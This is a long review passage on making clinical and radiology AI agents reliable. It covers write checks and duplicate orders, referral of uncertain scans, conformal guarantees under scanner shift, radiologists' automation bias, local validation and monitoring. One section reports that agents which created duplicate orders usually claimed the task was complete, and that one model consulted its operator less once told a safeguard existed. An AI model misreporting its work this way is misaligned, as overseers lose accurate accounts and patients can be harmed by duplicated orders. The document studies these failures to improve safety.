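The checklist clearly helped only Ministral. For these three models, the checks worked much better when a program ran them every time. With Llama, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist. MedGuard also makes more tool calls, but this doesn't explain the gains, since the same three models still improved by 14 to 21 points when every agent was limited to 12 calls.

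Outages make up almost a third of the 806 faults, and the order of calls may explain part of MedGuard's benefit against them. MedGuard makes some lookups of its own before passing on the agent's request, so a single error can hit one of those lookups and clear before the request goes out. When the testers aimed the error at the agent's own request, GPT-OSS scored 2.8 points lower with MedGuard than without it.

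The evidence from other records is weaker. On 100 questions about a different group of patients, each asked once with each of five faults, Qwen3.5 gave 130 correct answers out of 500 with MedGuard and 108 with a checklist. GPT-OSS gave 187 and 175. Chance could account for both differences. No clinician assessed how any of these errors would have affected a patient.

### When a saved order is not yet visible

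MedGuard's rule for repeating a write assumes that a saved order shows up in the next search and that nobody else is placing the same order. Zhan and colleagues made the first assumption false by hiding the saved order from that search. All four models they tried failed all 60 runs with MedGuard. In the potassium example, the second search would find only number 17 even though the server had saved number 18. MedGuard would then treat the order as unsaved and send it again.

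The researchers broke the second assumption by having another user place an equivalent order at the same moment as the agent. GPT-OSS then succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard and in three without it. In radiology, the other user might be a doctor who requests a follow-up CT while the agent is requesting the same scan.

A better check wouldn't solve the first problem. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this for a closely related fault, in which the original request is still on its way. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes when a request has been lost. It must then resend the request within those ten minutes. If the original instead takes eleven minutes to arrive, the agent has the same information during the first ten, so it still resends the request. The original then arrives, and the record has two orders.

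Waiting before checking reliably prevents duplicates only if the longest possible delay is known. Li tested agents on simulated services such as billing and email, with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. Even when the software waited an hour before checking, 16% of runs ended with a duplicate.

The established remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The server acts only once on each key, so resending the request with the same key does no harm. When Li let every type of write accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because an agent had sent its first attempt without a key. Models don't always reuse a key, either. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a second, unnecessary one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when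 the second was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". It is safer for the software around the model to attach the key.

Li's tests also suggest that stronger models need MedGuard's write check less than Zhan and colleagues' small models do. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs when the server had saved the request and only the reply was missing. They were told to do everything exactly once, and they usually checked before retrying. But when the original request was late, they created duplicates in 56% of runs.

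When agents created a duplicate, they rarely reported it, and in 90% of those runs they reported the task as complete. Agents were more careful when they had no way to check. In that case, the leading models asked a human operator in 87% of runs with a fault, and they created fewer duplicates than when they could run a search that might be out of date. Li also found that a safeguard can make agents less cautious. When GPT-6 Sol was told that a safeguard would verify every retry, it asked the operator in 3% of late-request runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

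### What software can verify

A program can check patient identity exactly by comparing the identifier on a record with the one in the request. Language models do this badly on their own. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, a preprint, agents copied diagnosis codes from emergency visits into a patient's record and could enter "UNKNOWN" for uncertain cases. When one visit carried another patient's details, GPT-4.1 flagged it in 17.4% of runs. When only one digit of the record number was changed, it never flagged the error. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, recommends fixed checks on patient identifiers before an agent acts.

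*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) gives an example of such checks for MedAgentBench. If a name matches several patients, the rules block every call except further patient searches until one match remains. They also block any write until the agent has restated the patient's name and date of birth and the user has confirmed them. The rules apply however persuasive the model's reasoning is, but they depend on correct source data. If a radiographer selects the wrong patient at the scanner, the image and its record carry the same wrong identifier, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

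Dates, test codes, the status of a report and the number of matching orders can all be checked in this way, because the right value exists somewhere in the system. No such value exists for the content of an image. Suppose an agent fetches last year's chest X-ray report, in which the radiologist missed a small nodule and described the lungs as clear. The report is the latest one for the right patient and the radiologist has signed it, so it would pass every check of the kind MedGuard makes, and the agent would receive the mistake as verified evidence. The same would happen if a classifier gave a false result for the right film.

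A safeguard closer to radiology has the same limit. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) places fixed rules and a language-model checker before every write. The checker compares the agent's text with its sources and looks for changes such as "possible" becoming "definite", or an old finding becoming a new one. In one run, the safeguards blocked an agent's summary of a CT report. The agent removed the offending statement and asked for someone to communicate the patient's pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in person. This kind of check can catch a summary that departs from the report, but it passes a faithful summary of a report that misreads the scan.

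The part that software can't verify is also harder for current agents. Maksudov and colleagues tested ten models on finding and outlining abnormalities on chest CT. All of them scored at least 89% for carrying out the tool calls, but between 0% and 25% for the outlines. When a simulated detector gave them the location of the abnormality, outline scores rose to between 69% and 100%.

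## Passing uncertain cases to a radiologist

An agent that is unsure of its reading of a scan may do best to decline to answer and refer the case to a radiologist, because looking up records cannot confirm what the scan shows. Referral protects patients only if the agent refers most of the cases it would get wrong and the radiologist then reads those cases correctly.

### How AT-CXR decides

*AT-CXR*, a preprint by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), describes an agent that checks chest X-rays for pulmonary oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. The agent files each film as positive or negative, or gives it a suggested label and queues it for a radiologist.

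The agent starts with two numbers. One is a classifier's probability that the film shows oedema. The other measures how unfamiliar the film is. A program calculates features that describe the brightness and texture of the whole image, then compares them with the same features in a reference set, such as the training films. The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

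Here z is the list of the film's features, μ is the list of their averages in the reference set, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. The agent treats a film as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds that of 95% of the reference films, so it also flags about one in twenty ordinary films.

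The agent may accept the classifier's answer at once only if the film is familiar and the confidence is at least 0.60. Otherwise it must refer the film or run further checks, of which it has three:

- It can rerun the classifier on slightly flipped, rotated or contrast-adjusted copies. It may accept the answer if the scores barely vary (a standard deviation of at most 0.05) and their average is still at least 0.60.
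- It can put the film to a vote of four classifiers and accept the answer if at least three agree.
- It can show the film to GPT-4.1-mini. This always ends in referral, with the model's answer as the suggested label, because the model reads these films less accurately than the classifiers do.

One version of AT-CXR runs the checks in this order. In the other, GPT-4.1-mini also chooses the next step, within the same limits.

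An unfamiliar film doesn't always reach a radiologist, since agreement among three of the four classifiers is enough to accept it. All four learned from the same films, so a new scanner could mislead them together. Li, Jiang and colleagues also define confidence oddly, as the probability of oedema, so a film scored at 0.02 would fail the 0.60 test even though the classifier is almost sure there is no oedema. The software may treat such films more sensibly than the description suggests.

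### Error and the share of cases answered

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the system is less confident when it is wrong.

The test used 1,000 frontal films from the NIH collection, half of them with oedema. The team ranked the films by confidence and calculated the error at different levels of coverage.

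| System | Error with every film answered | Error on the most confident 80% | Share answered with at most 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet-150, the agent's first classifier | 13.8% | 9.1% | 60.3% |
| EfficientNet-V2, the best single classifier | 12.2% | 6.5% | 68.6% |
| AT-CXR, fixed order | 6.2% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| AT-CXR, language model chooses | 4.7% | 1.4% | 98.9% |

With the language model choosing, AT-CXR got about 47 of the 1,000 films wrong. About 11 of those errors were among its 800 most confident answers, and about 36 were among the other 200. Its error rate was therefore about 1.4% in the first group and 18% in the second, so on this collection its confidence helped identify the films it was more likely to get wrong. The 98.9% in the last column partly reflects the agent's low starting error, which was below 5% when it answered every film.

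Li, Jiang and colleagues don't report how many films the agent referred. The first column also counts the suggested labels on referred films as answers. A hospital therefore can't tell from the paper how much work the agent would leave for its radiologists.

The source of the improvement is unclear too. If four classifiers were each right 87% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote with ties broken by a coin flip would be right 95.4% of the time. AT-CXR's 95.3% is about as good, which is surprising for networks trained on the same films. The team didn't remove the checks one at a time to see which mattered. Hospitals would also see oedema in far fewer than half of their films. If 5% of films showed it, the published precision and sensitivity imply about 30 false alarms for every 47 true ones.

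### The same confidence at a new hospital

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 studies, answers 700 and refers 300 to a radiologist. At the hospital where its developers set the referral threshold, 3% of its answers are wrong, which makes 21 mistakes. At a new hospital its confidence scores look the same, so it again answers 700 and refers 300, but 10% of its answers are wrong, which makes 70 mistakes. The 49 extra mistakes are silent failures because neither the radiologists' workload nor anything the agent reports about itself has changed.

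A stricter confidence threshold might help. If the 400 most confident answers at the new hospital still have an error rate of 3%, the agent could answer only those and make 12 mistakes, but it would have to refer the other 600 studies. If the error rate is 10% at every level of confidence, no threshold will lower it. Confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital are needed to tell which is true.

AT-CXR's test for unfamiliar films is meant to catch this kind of change. It might detect a scanner that alters the texture of every image, but it is less likely to detect differences in a hospital's patients that hardly affect overall brightness and texture. All the test films came from the NIH collection, so the experiment doesn't show how the check performs on films from elsewhere.

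### EVADE's second look

In *EVADE*, also a preprint, Raiaan and Fahad (2026) try to make a single general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, decline to answer when it should, without extra tools or training. The model answers a question about an image, and a program estimates the model's confidence by combining the probability it assigned to the words of its answer with the confidence it states. If the combined estimate is high enough, the program keeps the answer.

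If the model's first answer isn't confident enough, the model picks the region of the image most relevant to the question, and the program enlarges that region and prompts the model again. If the two answers agree and the more confident one clears a second threshold, EVADE returns that answer. If they disagree, the model receives both views together and answers a third time. EVADE abstains if confidence is still too low.

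Declining should leave a system with the questions it answers well. In two of the three collections, it didn't.

| Collection | Same model answering every question: correct | Share EVADE answered | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 74.1% | 96.8% | 72.0% |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 70.7% | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 63.9% | 70.5% | 68.9% |

Raiaan and Fahad report no significant change in accuracy on any collection. The statistics support this, but it is a weak result for a method that leaves out the doubtful questions. The method improved calibration more clearly. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.317 to 0.173 on PathVQA, and by smaller but significant amounts on the other two collections.

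A plain confidence threshold did worse. With it, the model answered 46.4% of the SLAKE questions and got 59.6% of those right. Since the model was right on 70.7% of all the questions, it must have been right on about 80% of the ones it declined. It was less accurate when it was more confident, so a hospital that relied on this threshold would have sent radiologists the easier cases.

The program enlarges part of the image to give the model new evidence, so that it doesn't simply approve its own answer, a habit that Jin and colleagues documented. The results hardly changed when the program showed the full image again or enlarged a random region instead. The model chose sensible regions (they overlapped the marked anatomy more than random ones did) but couldn't use them to correct itself, as Raiaan and Fahad acknowledge. Most of the gain came from checking whether two answers agreed. The program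 skips that check when the model's first answer is confident, which happened for 56% of the questions on SLAKE.

The two systems' scores aren't comparable, because AT-CXR answers one yes-or-no question with classifiers trained for that question. But both systems depend on a confidence threshold set with old cases, and neither paper tests whether that threshold still works at a new hospital.

### A guarantee with a condition

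Conformal prediction is a way of setting such thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses. For a target of 90%, the guarantee is

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 0.90

where x is a new image, y is its true diagnosis and C(x) is the set.

In the simplest version, a tester takes 99 images with known diagnoses that were not used in training. Each image's score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The tester sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.70. The set for a new image then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. If the classifier gives oedema a probability of 0.85, the set contains only "oedema". If it gives oedema 0.60, "no oedema" has a probability of 0.40, so the set contains both and an agent could refer the image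 to a radiologist.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. The new image's score brings the total to 100. If the new image is the same sort of case as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of any result. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though the sets will be larger.

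A new scanner breaks the condition if it makes the classifier give true diagnoses lower probabilities. More of the new scores then fall near the top of the ranking. If a quarter of them exceed 0.70, up from a tenth before, the sets contain the right diagnosis only 75% of the time, and no one can tell this from the sets alone.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, demonstrated this problem using microscope images of tissue from five clinics. They trained classifiers to detect tumours on images from three of the clinics. The guarantee held for new images from those three but failed for images from the other two. It also failed when they changed the proportion of images with tumours but not the clinics.

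Coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease from patient data, not images. On a different population, the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 22% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients. The paper recommends treating a fall in coverage as a warning that a model is being used outside the conditions it was built for, but measuring coverage again requires knowing the patients' true diagnoses.

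Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across cases. On photographs of seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues met the overall target, but the sets left out the correct diagnosis too often for melanoma and included it more often than necessary for harmless moles. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the accuracy of an agent that answers only when the set contains one diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues give two examples of how a yes-or-no test could include the right answer in 90% of cases. In the first, 80% of cases get only the right answer, 10% get only the wrong one and 10% get both. In the second, 90% get both and 10% get only the wrong one. An agent that referred every case with both answers would be wrong on 11% of the cases it answered in the first example and on all of them in the second.

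Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification for referral. This method uses cases with known diagnoses to find a confidence threshold above which accuracy meets a target with high probability. It can require many of these calibration cases. On the tissue images, 10,000 calibration images supported a higher guaranteed accuracy than 1,000 did. The calibration cases also have to resemble those the system will be used on.

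### Repairing the guarantee

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on local cases. When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated the sets with 1,000 images from the two new clinics, the guarantee held there again. Each of those images needs a trusted diagnosis, a requirement that also slowed the resetting of Mia's threshold in Grampian.

Other remedies need fewer local diagnoses or protect particular groups. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several. Weighting gives more influence to old cases that resemble the new ones. If bedside films made up 10% of the old cases and make up 30% of the new ones, each old bedside film counts three times. This works when only the mix of images has changed, but it can't help if none of the old images resemble the new scanner's. Calibrating separately within groups keeps a small group's errors from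 being hidden in the average, but each group needs enough cases of its own. Online methods adjust the threshold as results come in, which is slow where diagnoses take months.

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review, recommends much the same remedies for brain scans pooled from machines of different field strengths, but does not test them. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, tested a method that uses the classifier's own guesses in place of new diagnoses. The prediction sets lost less coverage but grew larger. The test used standard collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, so the method's value for a hospital is still uncertain.

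### What radiologists do with a wrong suggestion

If a referred case reaches a radiologist, or the hospital has a radiologist check every answer, the safeguard depends on a person who has seen the agent's output.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

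| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. They do not measure how much worse the radiologists did than when reading alone, because the figures in the middle column include any help from correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that it was wrong on 30% of the 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The study does show that experience reduces the effect but does not remove it.

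*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real product, Lunit's software, with 10 readers from the British screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with the software's prompts. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to five or six. This is an omission error, which Roy and colleagues define as missing what the automation failed to flag. An eye-tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when the readers had prompts than when they read unaided.

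False alarms did not have this effect. On the 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. They may have done better because it was their second reading, or a weak prompt may have reassured them. Taib's team concluded that companies should set thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But readers took longer when there were more prompts, with a median reading time of 25 seconds for no prompts and 34 seconds for four or more.

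False alarms did sway readers in another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Aneurysms are bulges in an artery wall. Inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable with false-positive findings on screen, compared with 19 of 30 without them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers, so the comparison between experience levels is based on very few people.

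### How often agreement does harm

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI output may have been wrong before seeing it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes these cases from commission errors, in which a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI's output was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong, so only 12 were commission errors. With AI help, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right.

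The 12 cases in which pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one still matter. Of the 120 cases the AI got wrong, the pathologists ended up right in 26 and gave a different wrong diagnosis in one, so at most 39 of their unaided diagnoses can have been right. They therefore gave up at least three in ten of their correct diagnoses. The total harm was small because the AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time, but a new scanner would raise that error rate.

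### Attempts to reduce the effect

One approach is to withhold a model's uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) finds that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but made people miss more positive cases. They may take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, as Taib's readers seem to have done when the software did not mark a cancer.

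AT-CXR attaches a suggested label to every film it refers to a radiologist. The label can come from GPT-4.1-mini, which by itself was right on only 79.8% of the test films. The referred films are also likely to be harder than average, so the radiologist sees the suggested label on the films where it deserves the least weight. The agent could withhold the label until the radiologist has recorded a reading.

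*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece by the breast radiologist Pesapane, recommends that order of work for all AI output and calls it the cheapest protection available. GEMINI's routine readers also worked without seeing Mia's results, but the study had no comparison group that saw them first, so it doesn't measure how much this helped. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. This is hard to do at a hospital that has just changed its scanner.

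### Is human review enough?

People catch errors that software can't. *Clinical AI in Radiology* argues for having radiologists review and edit AI output before it enters the patient's record, so that they remain responsible for the final reading. Reader studies give this some support. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong first reading when it came from AI than when it came from a colleague, and their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high.

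Yet in the same study, final accuracy was 80.8% when AI read first and 85.0% when a person did. The AI raised more false alarms at its chosen threshold, and the second readers' scepticism didn't offset them. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, note that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that people and AI will catch each other's errors. Readers can also come to trust a result more without looking at the image again. When residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed only their confidence after seeing AI output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

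Skilled readers can also do worse with software prompts. Roy and colleagues cite a study of older detection software whose prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 points for the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating.

The evidence favours human review over none, but it doesn't support treating review as a fix for domain shift. Suppose a radiologist checks every answer from the agent that answers 700 of the 1,000 studies. Alone, the radiologist would be right on 80% of the studies the agent gets wrong, but abandons three in ten of those correct readings after seeing the agent's answer, the lowest rate among the lung pathologists. At the original hospital, review corrects about 12 of the agent's 21 mistakes and leaves 9. At the new one, it corrects about 39 of 70 and leaves 31, which is more than the agent made at the original hospital without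 review. The radiologist also reads all 1,000 studies, so the agent saves no reading.

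## Testing and monitoring at the hospital that will use the system

Whether radiologists' checks are enough depends on how often the system is wrong at their hospital, and they can't tell this from the system's confidence. The hospital can measure the error rate directly through local validation, which means testing the system on the hospital's own recent cases before using it, but every test case needs a trusted diagnosis. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, a preprint from August 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues studied how well a new hospital could estimate a model's reliability from only 25 to 200 labelled judgments.

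They tested three models that accept images and text: MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B and LLaVA-Med 7B. MedRAX uses CheXagent and LLaVA-Med as tools. Each model classified six findings, such as pneumothorax, as present or absent on chest X-rays from three institutions. The test included 3,066 studies from MIMIC-CXR, 3,851 from OpenI, a US collection of mostly routine outpatients, and 4,998 from PadChest, a collection from a Spanish regional hospital.

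A judgment counted as right if it matched the collection's label, which software had extracted from a written report. A team member reread 150 studies and agreed only moderately with the labels (kappa 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The audit therefore measures agreement with imperfect labels rather than clinical correctness.

### Pooling results or updating local counts

A new hospital has few labels, but it may know how the model performed elsewhere. Pooling fits one statistical model to the results from all the hospitals. Updating treats the results from elsewhere as a limited amount of prior data and adds the local counts to it.

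Suppose a model's reports of fluid around the lung were right 90% of the time at other hospitals, and the new hospital gives that record the weight of 20 judgments, 18 of them right. It then checks 50 local judgments and finds 30 right. The updated estimate is (18 + 30) / (20 + 50) = 48/70, or 69%. If the hospital had instead added the 50 local judgments to 10,000 from elsewhere, 9,030 of 10,050 would be right, and the estimate would still be about 90%.

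Yu and colleagues set the weight of the prior experience with a formula:

κ = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1

Here κ is the number of judgments that prior experience counts for, with a minimum of 1. The average agreement rate is μ, and v is how much that rate varies between institutions, findings and answers. With an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, κ is about 20, as in the example. If the standard deviation were 20 points, κ would be only 1.25 and the estimate would be 61%, close to the local figure of 60%. Past results therefore count for less when the model's reliability has varied a lot.

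Each institution in turn served as the new hospital. The methods received that hospital's local labels, and most also used the results from the other two institutions. They then estimated the probability that each remaining judgment was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated and actual rates. The comparison left out LLaVA-Med because its answers did not vary with the image.

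| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rate from all the judgments | 0.118 | 0.109 |
| Pooled model with separate terms for each institution and finding | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| The same pooled model with extra weight on local labels | 0.087 | 0.059 |
| Local labels only | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Local counts added to prior experience | 0.085 | 0.054 |

Updating local counts lowered the Brier score by about a quarter compared with the ordinary pooled model. Giving local labels extra weight in the pooled model removed most of the difference, which suggests that results from elsewhere had outweighed the local ones. Using only local labels worked about as well as updating, so the benefit seems to come from the local labels rather than the prior experience. Yu and colleagues don't recommend either method over the other.

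The advantage over pooling is also less certain than it looks from the averages. It was 0.084 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.008 on OpenI, and the pooled model was very slightly better on PadChest. With only three institutions, the uncertainty interval for the average runs from the lowest of these results to the highest and includes zero.

When the team chose a method for each new hospital based on how the methods had performed at other hospitals, the average Brier score was 0.108, worse than always using either of the two best methods.

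Even 200 labels give only rough estimates, because dividing them among six findings and two possible answers leaves an average of about 17 for each combination. The updating method's 95% intervals were about 30 points wide on average, yet they contained the later result only 87.0% of the time, and 78.2% on MIMIC-CXR. A hospital using this method should treat the intervals as too narrow.

### When 97% agreement means little

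Results from other institutions could be badly misleading. In one case, they would have put a model's agreement at 97.0%, but the rate at the new institution was 60.2%.

Disease frequency probably explains much of the gap. Each finding was present in at most 9.3% of the labelled PadChest cases, so a program that always answered "absent" would agree with more than 90% of the labels there. MedGemma did this, reporting nothing as present in 21,862 judgments. On MIMIC-CXR, the findings were present in 19% to 97% of the labelled cases, so always answering "absent" would have been wrong far more often. Labelling may also account for part of the gap, because the MIMIC-CXR rates cover only cases with a definite label, which left 3,912 of MedGemma's 18,547 judgments.

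A local test should measure sensitivity as well as overall agreement. CheXagent missed essentially every labelled case of five findings on PadChest. On MIMIC-CXR, it missed between 8% and 44% of cases, depending on the finding.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When the team asked a separate yes-or-no question about each finding instead of requesting a description, LLaVA-Med went from reporting no findings to reporting every one, and the other two models' accuracy fell by 3.0 and 11.4 points. An agent's language model writes the questions for tools like these, so changing the prompt or the language model could change a tool's reliability even if the tool stayed the same. The hospital would then need to repeat the local test.

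### How many cases a hospital needs

Sensitivity depends only on patients with the disease, so measuring it for an uncommon disease takes many studies. If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 2,000 consecutive studies to collect 100 positive cases. If the tool flags 85 of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07

The true sensitivity could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Halving this 7-point margin would take four times as many studies, or about 8,000. If the 2,000 studies come equally from four scanner models, each model has only 25 positive cases and a margin of 14 points, which is too wide to show which scanner lowers sensitivity.

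Specificity is much easier to measure. The same 2,000 studies include 1,900 healthy patients, so a specificity of 90% would have a margin of error of only about 1.3 points.

A hospital can save work by searching its archive for 100 positive cases and adding 200 negative ones. The margin of error for sensitivity is still seven points, but radiologists have to confirm 300 cases instead of 2,000. But a search of old reports finds only disease that a radiologist noticed, so the test may leave out the hardest cases. Because a third of the patients in this test set are ill, the hospital must use its real disease frequency to work out how many alarms would be true.

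### Testing an agent in stages

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) announced that its council had approved its first practice parameter (a statement of recommended practice) for imaging AI. In the text put to the council, ACR advises hospitals to test a product on local images from various scanner makers, models and protocols, and to agree on acceptable results beforehand. Hospitals can run the test in an isolated system or with a small number of users. The text covers generative AI but doesn't describe a test for an agent that calls several tools. The staged test below combines ACR's advice with inferences from studies of agents.

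| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can find | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tool alone | Runs every tool on local cases with trusted diagnoses | A tool that has lost accuracy or needs a new threshold | Recommended practice for AI products |
| Whole agent | Runs the agent on the same cases and compares its errors with the tools' | Whether the agent corrects, repeats or adds errors | Inference |
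| Repeated runs | Runs each case several times | Answers that change when nothing else has | Inference |
| Silent running | Runs the agent on current patients but hides its answers from clinicians | Missing images, failed calls and unfamiliar patients | Inference for agents, though Kelly and colleagues tested a mammography tool this way |

Using the same cases in the first two stages lets the hospital trace errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 films, and two agents that use it are each wrong on 90. The first agent corrected 30 of the classifier's errors and added 20 of its own, while the second corrected 90 and added 80. If a new scanner doubled the classifier's errors to 200 and the agents corrected and added errors at the same rates, the first agent would be wrong on about 158 films and the second on about 91. The hospital could not have predicted this difference from the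 agents' equal scores in the original test.

Running an agent several times on each film can distinguish two problems that produce the same average accuracy. An agent that is right in 80% of runs on every film is unstable. If its runs are independent, the majority answer from five runs will be right 94% of the time. An agent that is always right on 80% of films and always wrong on the rest has the same average, but taking the majority answer won't improve it. In Li, Jia and colleagues' experiment, MedRAX fell somewhere between these extremes, answering about a fifth of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

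Silent running tests the connections between systems as well as the models. It could reveal a fault like the one in GEMINI, where a coding error kept thousands of women's images from reaching Mia. A hospital that takes 100 chest films a day would see about 100 cases of a disease present in 5% of them in 20 days, though confirming the diagnoses could take much longer. Silent running can't measure how far radiologists would follow the agent's mistakes, because they never see its answers. Measuring this requires a further trial with a few users, one of the forms of local testing that ACR describes.

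### Simulating a scanner change

A hospital can also look for weaknesses before a scanner change by altering images it already has. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that runs such tests on image classifiers. It asks the user about the clinical task and the equipment. Two language-model agents then debate which measures and image changes suit the case, choosing from 22 types of change, such as blurring or small rotations. ModelAuditor applies the chosen changes to a sample of the images, compares the classifier's results and writes a report. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

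In one test, the user planned to use a melanoma classifier with smartphone photographs from rural clinics. ModelAuditor found that modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. On photographs from other hospitals, the classifier's AUROC fell by more than 15%. Those photographs varied in lighting and framing, which is consistent with the weaknesses ModelAuditor had identified but doesn't prove that those weaknesses caused the drop.

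The written report needs checking against the numbers. According to the report, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss more than half.

Kuhn and Buettner also retrained classifiers with the image changes that ModelAuditor recommended. They report that this recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost at new sites. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it, but it could still use the audit to decide which scanners to test first.

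ModelAuditor can miss real shifts because it only changes images the hospital already has. It can't add patients with unfamiliar anatomy or reproduce another hospital's labelling habits. A manufacturer's new processing software, like the upgrade in Grampian, may also change images in a way that none of the 22 types imitates. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that simulations can never cover every possible shift and that hospitals still need to monitor models in use.

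The same method could help test a whole agent, although the study covers only single classifiers. Giving an agent altered films could cause several of its tools to make errors in common. Roy and colleagues instead corrupted one tool's output, which can't produce shared errors.

### What to watch after the system goes live

Drift is a change in performance or input data over time after a system is put into use. ACR recommends continuous monitoring of accuracy, calibration and drift, with separate results for each patient group. It also advises hospitals to log when users accept, reject or override an output and to decide in advance who can switch a system off. Regulators are also considering monitoring requirements.

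Four kinds of signal are worth monitoring in an agent. Three are close to what ACR recommends, and the suggestion to track the fourth, disagreement between tools, is inferred from experiments.

| Signal | Example | How soon it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner model, software version, image brightness, missing images | The same day | Whether a change affects accuracy |
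| Scores and alarms | Share of films flagged on each machine | Days to weeks | Missed disease, and the reason for a change |
| Tool disagreement | Share of films on which the classifier and report generator conflict | Days to weeks | Errors that the tools share |
| Later outcomes | Signed reports, biopsies, follow-up scans | Days to years | Disease that nobody has found yet |

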